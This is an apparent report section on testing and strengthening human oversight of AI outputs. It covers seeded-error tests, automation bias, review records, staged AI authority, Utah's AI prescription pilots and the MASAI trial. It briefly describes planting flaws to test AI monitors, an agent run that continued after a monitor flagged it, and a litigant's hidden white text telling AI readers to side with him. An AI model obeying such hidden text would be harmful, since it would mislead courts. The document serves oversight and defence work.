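Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that someone who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. They therefore also test reviewers on outputs known to be sound, and combine the two results in a standard measure of how well a person can tell wrong from right:

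*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 75 percent of errors and objects to 5 percent of sound outputs has a *d′* of 2.32. One who catches 90 percent but objects to 25 percent of sound outputs has a *d′* of 1.96. The second reviewer catches more errors because she objects more readily, not because she is better at recognizing them. But in Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 wrong and 100 sound cases measures *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25, so a test of that size could not reliably distinguish these two people.

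An institution should also decide whether reviewers may use their usual automated tools during the test. Gan and Gan simulated an organization that relied on an excellent automated checker and gave its staff no routine practice. The organization detected 99.3 percent of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5 percent when it first failed. These figures come from a model rather than a workplace, but an office that tests its reviewers only with the checker running won't find out whether they can catch errors without it.

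AI companies have begun to plant failures in records of their agents' work to test the automated monitors that check those records. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They propose planting flaws, such as code with a hidden way in for attackers, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. They also suggest giving managers flawed AI proposals on major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, to see how many they override. A test that starts at the monitors measures the whole system but may reveal little about the reviewers. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, and people read about 50 of them, so few planted flaws might reach a person. To measure the reviewers themselves, the company would have to place some flaws among those 50.

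### Planting errors safely

Seeded errors are best based on mistakes the AI has already made, such as those found by appeals or a blind second review. A tester can put the same kind of mistake into a new case and vary how hard it is to spot. A misspelled statute may be too easy to catch, and an error that nobody could detect from the file would not test the reviewer.

Houston's laboratory makes its tests resemble real cases. Its quality division, which is separate from the analysts, invents a suspect and an offence, prepares evidence with a known answer, and sends it through the police property room in ordinary packaging. Of 901 mock cases completed from 2015 to 2018, analysts recognized 51 as tests. The secrecy is worth the effort because laboratories in a 1977 study, cited by Hundl and colleagues, made more errors on disguised samples than on samples they knew to be tests.

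The laboratory also keeps its mock cases out of real investigations. Staff who supply fingerprints for these cases are registered under false names in the local fingerprint database. The mock cases involve only property and other nonviolent crimes, because the laboratory's rules limit fingerprint searches for those crimes to the local database. Its DNA analysts must compare unknown profiles with an internal list of staff and purchased samples, which keeps the mock profiles out of the national DNA database.

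An office reviewing AI outputs needs similar barriers. A Nevada referee who ran the hearing would know if an appeal was invented, so a tester would have to alter a real draft, perhaps by inserting a repealed section of the law. If the referee signed it, the system would have to hold the ruling, tell her about the planted error and give her the original draft to review. It would also have to delete the altered text so that no colleague could copy it. An institution that can't reliably stop a planted error from taking effect should use closed cases or a practice queue and accept that reviewers may be more alert than usual.

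A test of reviewers should count the cases they pass to someone else separately from the ones they decide. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report that Houston's examiners made no false matches and no false exclusions in 558 blind comparisons. But the examiners called 225 of them, or 40 percent, inconclusive, including 74 percent of the pairs from different guns. The laboratory had deliberately included poor evidence, and it accepts "inconclusive" as a proper answer when the marks are unclear. A reviewer of AI outputs might likewise avoid every mistake by passing difficult cases to someone else.

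### Fake weapons at the airport

Airport security has used seeded errors for decades. Threat image projection superimposes a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb on the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report it, the system reveals that the threat was fictional and she examines the bag again without it. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. US aviation officials introduced the system to make screeners more diligent and record their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Agence Europe reported that an EU regulation that took effect in 2008 called for limits on how many bags contain a fictional threat and for regular updates to the stored images.

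The largest study of the method in this report covers almost 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fictional threats also tended to find more of the real ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in a screener's score went with nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found 79 percent of the real items and a larger share of the fictional ones, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons they would miss.

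Even those comparisons need a lot of data. In the first half-year, a screener's score became reliable enough for a rough comparison after 93 fictional threats. By the last half-year it took 189, because average scores had risen and most screeners had similar scores near the top. More than half of the screeners had not seen that many. A score that decides whether someone must retrain should be even more reliable. An office that spreads 60 seeded errors among ten reviewers will have six results for each person, far too few to judge any of them individually.

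It is less certain whether the method makes screeners better. It gives them feedback and more threats to find, and both should make them less likely to miss rare items. At this airport, though, fictional threats still appeared in only 2.9 percent of bags. Scores could have risen because screening improved or because screeners grew familiar with the images, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. The study had no comparison group that worked without fictional threats.

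Screeners can also learn to recognize the test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged 34 percent to contain visible flaws or unrealistic situations, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those on bags. A screener who learns to spot these flaws could score well and still miss a real gun. Seeded errors in text could have the same problem if, for example, one tester wrote them all in a style unlike the AI's.

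The feedback can also lead a screener to miss a real weapon. If the system tells her that the suspicious object she reported was not a fictional threat, she may conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend continuing with covert tests. Reviewers of AI outputs should likewise learn whether an error was planted only after they have handled it as a real one.

### What a review record should contain

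None of these tests can establish what happened in one particular case. For that, an outsider needs a record detailed enough to reconstruct the review. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, gives the example of a doctor who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, many hospitals could show that the override happened, but few could show what was on the doctor's screen. In reply, Royce Priem pointed out that nobody can recover such details unless a system captured them at the time. A useful record would contain:

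- the exact output, the version of the AI that produced it, and any confidence score the reviewer saw;
- the material the AI received, what the reviewer could see, and which documents she opened;
- the sources she checked the output against and what she found;
- her decision and her reasons, including for an approval, and her own answer if she gave one before seeing the AI's;
- when the output arrived, when she opened it, when she decided, and when the decision took effect;
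- how many other cases she had that day and who set that number.

The AI and the reviewer may be working from different material. Hopkins describes a litigant who hid white text on a white background in his court filings, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. A person looking at the page would have seen nothing unusual.

The record needs several timestamps because a prompt review can still lead to a late intervention. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A single timestamp would not have shown most of that delay.

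Software can collect nearly all of this, so the reviewer needs to write only a few sentences. Those sentences are the weakest part of the record, since the analysts in Anthropic's trial often repeated the agent's arguments as their own. An institution can test its records by removing the decision from a few of them and giving them to an outsider. If the outsider can't tell what the reviewer checked or why those checks would support one decision over another, the record is inadequate even if the decision was right.

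### Which results should lead to action

Before seeing any results, an institution should set the largest share of wrong outputs it will accept after review. If that share is *t* and the AI's error rate is *e*, reviewers need to catch at least 1 − *t*/*e* of the errors. With *e* at 2 percent and *t* at 0.5 percent, they need to catch 75 percent. Catching 45 of 60 seeded errors meets this exactly, but the confidence interval extends down to 63 percent, and at that catch rate 0.74 percent of outputs would still be wrong. The office should test more before relying on that result, and it would need even larger samples to give the AI more authority.

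If reviewers caught only 30 of 60, the interval would run from about 38 to 62 percent, entirely below the rate the office needs. The office should then stop releasing outputs based on that review alone and recheck those it has already approved, starting with the ones that could do the most harm. It should also investigate immediately if reviewers miss even one error of a kind that could kill someone or put an innocent person in jail, whatever the overall score.

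Review times and override rates should prompt a better test before anyone is disciplined over them, unless the times are too short for anyone to have read the files. The test results should also go to someone who can change the work, because a reviewer who fails a seeded-error test can read the next file more carefully but usually can't shorten her queue of 400 files. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish people who correct single outputs from those who look for patterns across many cases and can redesign the task or retrain the system.

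## Changing the review so that errors are caught

If tests show that reviewers miss too many errors, an institution can change what they see, what they must do before approving, or how much work they get. The right change depends on why they miss errors, so the table lists the cause each change addresses. Researchers have tested the first four changes in controlled experiments. The case for most of the others rests on reasoning or related evidence.

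| Change | Cause it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Anchoring | Experiments, with conflicting results | Time; good advice rejected |
| Prompts and warnings | Uncritical acceptance | A few experiments, mostly favourable | Extra steps; misleading warnings |
| A case for each option | One-sided persuasion | Experiments, with conflicting results | Lower accuracy when the AI is usually right |
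| Marks on uncertain passages | Not knowing where to look | Experiments, with conflicting results | Less attention to unmarked errors |
| Fewer, targeted reviews | Too many approvals; rare errors | Arithmetic | Most outputs go unread |
| Caseload caps | Too little time | Studies of time pressure | Delay or more staff |
| Evidence the AI did not select | Nothing to check the output against | One small experiment; workplace records | Time |
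| Protection for disagreement | Penalties for objecting | Reasoning; experiments on pay | Some needless objections |
| Practice without AI | Loss of skill | Reasoning; mixed evidence of skill loss | Slower work |
| A check by a second model | Too few human checks | Limited and mixed | False alarms; shared errors |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Medicine has long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this method, called cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds,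 or clicking a button.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent under the three forcing designs and 49 percent without AI. Forcing therefore recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. But over all the questions, people did about equally well with immediate suggestions (56 percent) and with forcing (57 percent), which implies that forcing reduced accuracy from about 72 to 67 percent when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues also pooled the three designs, so their main result isn't specific evidence for having people judge before they see the AI's suggestion. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

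Later results are less encouraging. Judging first did not help in the heart-sound trial, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

An experiment by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, helps explain why. They asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one condition, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They were right 93.2 percent of the time, not significantly more often than when they saw its answer from the start. The errors, 6.8 percent of all decisions, had three sources:

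- in 4.0 percent of decisions, people kept a wrong answer despite correct advice;
- in 1.9 percent, they made the same mistake as the AI, so nothing prompted them to look again;
- in 0.9 percent, they gave up a correct answer.

Judging first is supposed to prevent the last kind of error, which was already the rarest.

An institution could instead keep the reviewer's first answer and not ask her to revise it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments has well-documented benefits. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which combining one face examiner's ratings with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. A benefits office can't average two rulings, but it could send disagreements to a third person. However, the reviewer has to do the whole task herself, which removes most of the time saved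 by using AI.

### Prompts and warnings

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy for the automation bias the researchers had found among AI-trained doctors. In a randomized trial, 72 such doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light.

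According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the advice, and their average rating determined the colour of the light. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent.

Doctors who saw the prompts scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Graders did not know which group each doctor was in. This is good evidence that the package helped, though the benefit may be small. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the light, and the reasoning score doesn't measure how many errors doctors caught. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to recognize than ChatGPT's own errors. A hospital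 should therefore test the light on real errors, because a green light beside wrong advice could make doctors less careful.

The questions reviewers are asked also affect how much they over-rely on AI. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, though users considered it more helpful. Asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone. Asking a Nevada referee "What does this draft assume about why the claimant left her job?" might therefore help more than asking "Have you reviewed this carefully?"

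Extra steps can make people quit. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (BIT, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 94 percent of people without AI finished the survey, compared with 70 percent of those who had to message an AI before answering and 65 percent when the AI asked them to reflect instead of giving answers. Most of the loss therefore came from having to use the AI at all, which included waiting for its replies. Employees can't simply leave, but they can click through a prompt without reading it.

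### Making the case for each option

A single recommendation with reasons gives a reviewer only one side of the argument. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared several alternatives in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Each group had 16 people, and each person judged whether 20 claims based on Wikipedia were true. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the correct answer and when it didn't.

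| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Compared with one explanation, arguments for both answers gained 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lost 14 when it was right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, they improve results overall only if

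21(1 − *a*) > 14*a*,

which means that the AI must be right less than 60 percent of the time. ChatGPT was right 78 percent of the time, so the single explanation did better overall, at about 76 percent against 69.

A similar calculation applies to debates between two AI advisers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 68 people with strong views about COVID-19. They judged 70.1 percent of claims correctly after a debate and 60.0 percent after hearing from one adviser. But the single adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, so it was right only about half the time. Going by the published results, people were right about 84 percent of the time when that adviser was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to a more accurate adviser, they would do better with it than with the debate as long as it was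 right more than about 70 percent of the time. Each claim took about 11 minutes.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit on unfamiliar scientific topics. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser did not help. Their adviser also argued for the true side in some runs and the false side in others. Two-sided presentation is therefore most promising for questions that the AI often gets wrong, and could do harm in a queue where 95 percent of outputs are sound.

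In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people AI answers to difficult exam problems, half of them wrong. People accepted 46.9 percent of the wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer, and 58.0 percent when they saw only arguments for it. Each group had 25 people and judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

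Designers can also leave out the recommendation and show only the evidence for each possibility. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that this improved accuracy and reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation, though people rejected slightly more good advice. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no gain in accuracy among 290 people solving word puzzles. Participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a recommendation.

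Benk and Miller still prefer showing evidence without a recommendation, because recommendations led people to report a theme in a puzzle on weaker evidence. This is reasonable where a false accusation is the worst mistake. But people working without AI were already very reluctant to report a theme, so the recommendations also made people less likely to miss one.

### Marking uncertain passages

Marking doubtful passages could direct a reviewer's limited time to where errors are most likely. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. However, Buçinca and colleagues found that adding a confidence figure to an explanation when the AI was unsure made no significant difference. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate but did not improve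 their decisions.

The results may differ because a mark's usefulness depends on the information it is based on. If ten of a draft's 100 statements are wrong and the software marks 20 statements, including six of the wrong ones, a reviewer who checks only those 20 can catch at most 60 percent of the errors. If she used to check the whole draft, she may catch fewer errors than before.

Marking a doubtful statement is more useful if the reviewer can easily check it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people, who relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Software could therefore mark contradictions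 within a draft and link each doubtful statement to the relevant page.

Most of these experiments used short tasks and people recruited online. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI Advice?* (2026) reviews such research and argues that it largely overlooks realistic decisions. An office should try a new screen on its own reviewers before depending on it.

### Fewer reviews, aimed at the riskiest outputs

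Suppose an office receives 2,000 AI outputs a month and has 100 hours to review them. Its reviewers can spend half an hour on each of 200 outputs, or three minutes on every output. A half-hour review catches 80 percent of errors, and a three-minute review catches 15 percent. The office may also have a score that predicts which outputs are wrong, based for example on past errors in similar cases. Assume the 200 highest-scoring outputs contain half of all the errors.

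| Policy | Errors caught if 5% of outputs are wrong (100 errors) | Errors caught if 1% are wrong (20 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Glance at all 2,000 | 15 | 3 |
| Examine 200 chosen at random | 8 | 1.6 |
| Examine the 200 with the highest scores | 40 | 8 |

Without a score, glancing at everything wins, because a random tenth of the outputs contains only about a tenth of the errors. With a good score, targeted review catches far more. If *s* is the share of all errors found among the 200 selected outputs, *c* the catch rate of a proper examination and *g* that of a glance, examining 200 is better when

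*s* × *c* > *g*.

For a random selection, *s* is 10 percent, so proper examination catches more errors only if a glance catches less than 8 percent of them. If a glance catches 15 percent, the score is worth using if it places at least 19 percent of the errors in the top 200, which doesn't require it to be very accurate.

The error rate changes how many errors are caught, but not which review method catches more, unless it also changes the catch rates. It may well change them, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. If 5 percent of all outputs are wrong, 25 percent of the 200 high-scoring ones are, so targeting those outputs may also make reviewers more alert.

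Glancing looks even worse if reviewers sometimes change sound outputs. If they wrongly change 1 percent of the 1,900 sound ones, they introduce 19 errors while catching 15, and the office would have been better off with no review. At the same rate, a reviewer of the targeted group would spoil only one or two of its 150 sound outputs.

The score should also reflect the harm an error would do. An output with a 2 percent chance of an error costing $5,000 has an expected loss of $100, so it should be reviewed before one with a 10 percent chance of an error costing $100, which has an expected loss of $10. The office should also examine some low-scoring outputs at random. In the first example, 50 errors remain among 1,800 low-scoring outputs, so properly examining 20 of them a month would catch about five errors a year, which is enough to notice if the score is missing an important kind of error.

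Targeting leaves 1,800 outputs unread, and the office should record them as unreviewed instead of having someone sign them. Where the law requires a person to decide every case, targeting can't replace that decision, so the office has to accept fewer cases or hire more reviewers.

### Caseload caps

A cap limits each reviewer to the number of files they can properly review in a day. If a file takes 25 minutes to read, the cap is at most 16 files in a seven-hour day. The institution also has to decide what happens to files over the cap, since the cap does nothing if staff must still clear the queue by evening.

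*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) offers some support for a cap on review speed. Pathology specialists' final estimates ended up about halfway between their own first assessment and the AI's, and this pull towards the AI appeared stronger under time pressure. Airport screeners also missed more when they had more images to examine per minute. But neither result shows what the cap should be, and extra time won't help a reviewer who has nothing to compare the output with. An office could set its cap by having reviewers check similar files at different speeds and finding the speed at which they start to catch a smaller share of errors.

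### Evidence the AI did not select

Allegheny's screeners could resist wrong scores partly because they heard the caller and could open the county's records. A referee likewise needs access to the hearing transcript and the claimant's documents, preferably before she sees a summary by the software that wrote the draft.

The experiment by Si and colleagues gives this idea some support. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read only the Wikipedia passages were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for those who also saw its explanation. This is weak evidence because each group had only 16 people, but it suggests that adding sources to a persuasive explanation may not undo its influence. Reading the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation.

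A separate search program had chosen the passages, and they contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5 percent of the claims. People did worse when some of the evidence was missing, so reviewers need to be able to search the whole file themselves. Even good evidence may not be enough, since doctors in the invented-drug experiments kept trusting the AI's labels after watching patients' results contradict them.

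### Protection for people who disagree

Nevada planned a procedure in which disagreeing with a draft took more work than signing it. An institution can reduce this imbalance by asking reviewers for a short reason whether they sign or disagree, and by having someone else do the follow-up work. UnitedHealth reportedly rated employees on how closely they matched the AI. An institution should stop doing this, and should let reviewers answer "I can't tell" without penalty.

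These protections rest mostly on common sense, but experiments with payment offer some support. Marcoccia and colleagues found that paying people for correct answers made them more likely to override an AI's wrong advice. In one study, it also raised the share who declined to answer from 1 to 7 percent. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments can't show whether the same payment would lead people to reject good advice. A bonus should therefore depend on reviewers' accuracy in cases with known answers, including cases where the AI is right, and never on how many objections they raise.

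### Practice without AI

To keep their skills, reviewers could do every tenth case without AI and then compare their answer with the AI's. In an office with 200 cases a week, where a case takes 30 minutes without AI and 10 with it, this would take almost seven extra hours a week. The office would also learn how accurate its staff are without AI, which it needs to know if the AI fails or the office withdraws it.

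Nobody has established how much practice is enough, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill. Practice probably needs feedback to work well. In Benk and Miller's experiment, everyone improved after ten practice puzzles with feedback, and those who had to weigh the evidence without a recommendation improved most. New employees may need more unaided work than experienced ones because they still have to learn the skill.

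### A second check by a different model

A second model can examine every output, including the 1,800 that people have no time to read. But two models may make the same mistake because they learned from similar data, or because both received a file with the same page missing. Let *k* be the share of the first model's errors that the second is certain to miss for such reasons, and *m* the share of the remaining errors that it misses. The share of errors that gets past both is

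*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*.

If *m* is 20 percent and the models share no errors, 20 of 100 errors get through. If they share half, 60 get through. Adding a third model with the same blind spots only lowers this to 52, and adding more of them can't lower it below 50.

Experiments with AI judges also give reason for caution. Carro and colleagues had groups of three to seven models judge debates, and none of their methods for combining the models' answers significantly improved accuracy, even as the groups grew. In groups of copies of one model, outnumbered judges changed their minds more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, which suggests that variety may matter more than the number of models. The judges were choosing between two arguments, though, and a model that looks for errors in a draft may do better. The physicians' trial,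 whose traffic light combined ratings from three models, is more encouraging.

The second model will also raise false alarms. In the office with 2,000 outputs and 100 errors, a checker that shares half of the first model's errors would flag 40 real errors. If it also flagged 10 percent of the correct outputs, it would add 190 false alarms, for 230 flags in total. Reviewers with time to examine 200 of these would catch about 28 errors. That is nearly twice as many as they would catch by glancing at everything, but fewer than the 40 they would catch with the better score.

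Before buying a second model, an institution should test it on errors the first model has made and count how many it misses. If it misses half, a model from a different company may help, but a program that looks up each citation in an official database is more likely to catch errors that both models share.

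## Widening or withdrawing an AI system's authority

Reviewers who reliably catch errors also measure how good the AI is. An institution has some reason to review less if they find almost nothing wrong for months, and a reason to take authority back from the AI if they begin to find more errors.

### Four stages of authority

In the first stage, often called shadow mode, an AI handles real cases, but the people who decide them never see its output. In the second, people review every output before it takes effect. In the third, people review only a sample beforehand, and the rest take effect immediately. In the last, the AI acts alone, and auditors examine some of its outputs afterwards.

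| Stage | Evidence that should allow the next stage |
|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The AI makes no more serious errors than the staff, in every important group of cases |
| Review of every output | Few errors in enough cases to rule out an unacceptable rate, from reviewers with a known catch rate |
| Review of a sample | Error rates stay low in the sample, and complaints don't point to worse outputs outside it |
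| Acting alone, with audits | No further stage; the AI keeps this authority only while audits stay good |

Shadow mode is the only one of the four stages in which people judge every case without seeing the AI's answer, so anchoring can't explain any agreement between them and the AI. Institutions may be tempted to skip this stage because it saves nobody any work.

### Utah's prescription renewals

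In January 2026 the AI company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions for people in Utah. A patient proves their identity online and photographs a pill bottle or label. The software checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It passes doubtful cases to a physician.

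Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state's AI office can arrange for regulators to suspend enforcement of a rule during a limited trial. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, set out three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians would review each prescription renewal before the pharmacy received it. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review each renewal afterwards. From then on, they would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

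Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that the figure of 250 applied to each class of medication, although the signed text applied it to all patients together. The state later adopted the stricter version. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

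The agreement sorts about 190 drugs into nine groups. If the new rule uses the same groups, physicians will review at least 250 prescriptions per group in advance, or 2,250 in total. The old rule required an average of 28 patients per group. But the group for blood thinners includes aspirin, so its 250 reviewed renewals could be nearly all aspirin, and physicians would learn little about the other four drugs.

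### What 250 cases without an error can show

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases reviewed, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 28 | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
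| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At an error rate of 1.2 percent, 120 of 10,000 renewals would be wrong. An institution needs about 300 cases without an error to show that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

These figures hold only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, 250 apparently clean cases are consistent with a true error rate as high as about 2.4 percent. Later cases must also resemble the first ones, and they may not if the earliest users are unusually healthy or good with computers.

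The Utah Department of Commerce describes a stricter test for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medication. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Legion could meet the first threshold with four disagreements, and the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent. Doctronic's agreement also uses how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no pass mark, so nobody can tell in advance which result would keep the company in phase one.

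### The first five months

Doctronic's AI recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests and referred the other 28 percent to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 percent. They considered 31 percent of the referrals overcautious.

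Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned, and that 97 percent of the AI's recommendations were approved by at least one of the two. This figure is probably too favourable, because the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The sample was also small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic.

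But physicians don't always agree with each other either. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that an independent evaluation has begun. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. About seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

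### What the physicians object to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its members called for its immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to let phase one continue, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to later phases.

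*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) quotes the board's chair, Alan Smith, who often finds that a patient's medical history has changed after six months. A blood thinner can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, complained that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic had offered a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its top diagnosis matched the clinician's 81 percent of the time, but diagnosing a new illness is a different task from deciding whether a drug is still suitable. A few months in shadow mode would have produced more relevant evidence.

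The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that the pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient received but not their laboratory results, blood pressure or new diagnoses. It still recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their health records. Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a physician's approval, and about a fifth of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Those are fair reasons not to demand perfect records. The memorandum also argues that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which recent test results matter most. This argument is less convincing, because the memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

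Missing records also limit what the agreement rate can show. The reviewing physicians judged renewals from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention newly diagnosed kidney disease, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal, and that will count as agreement in the pilot. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in June that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

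The objections have had some effect. The state removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The memorandum also proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal of three blood thinners, and a physician visit after about 90 days. It recommended that Doctronic delete the clause in its terms of service that says the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

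In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One company, Nolla Health, may use AI to write initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At first, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. To advance, the system needs at least 95 percent agreement and must not have missed any condition, such as pregnancy, that requires it to stop. Legion needs a higher rate, but Nolla's pilot covers only creams and similar treatments for mild acne.

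### MASAI and patient outcomes

A randomized trial can test whether patients do as well with AI as without it. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

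Radiologists using AI found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 percent fewer readings. The trial's main outcome was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which the last screening had missed. According to results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that AI support did not raise the number by 20 percent or more. It met that standard because the confidence interval extended only to an 18 percent increase.

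This is much stronger evidence than agreement between an AI and a physician, because a cancer that both missed could still appear later and count against the AI. However, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the trial supports removing the second reader in most cases, but not removing the first. The trial didn't measure deaths, and some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm.

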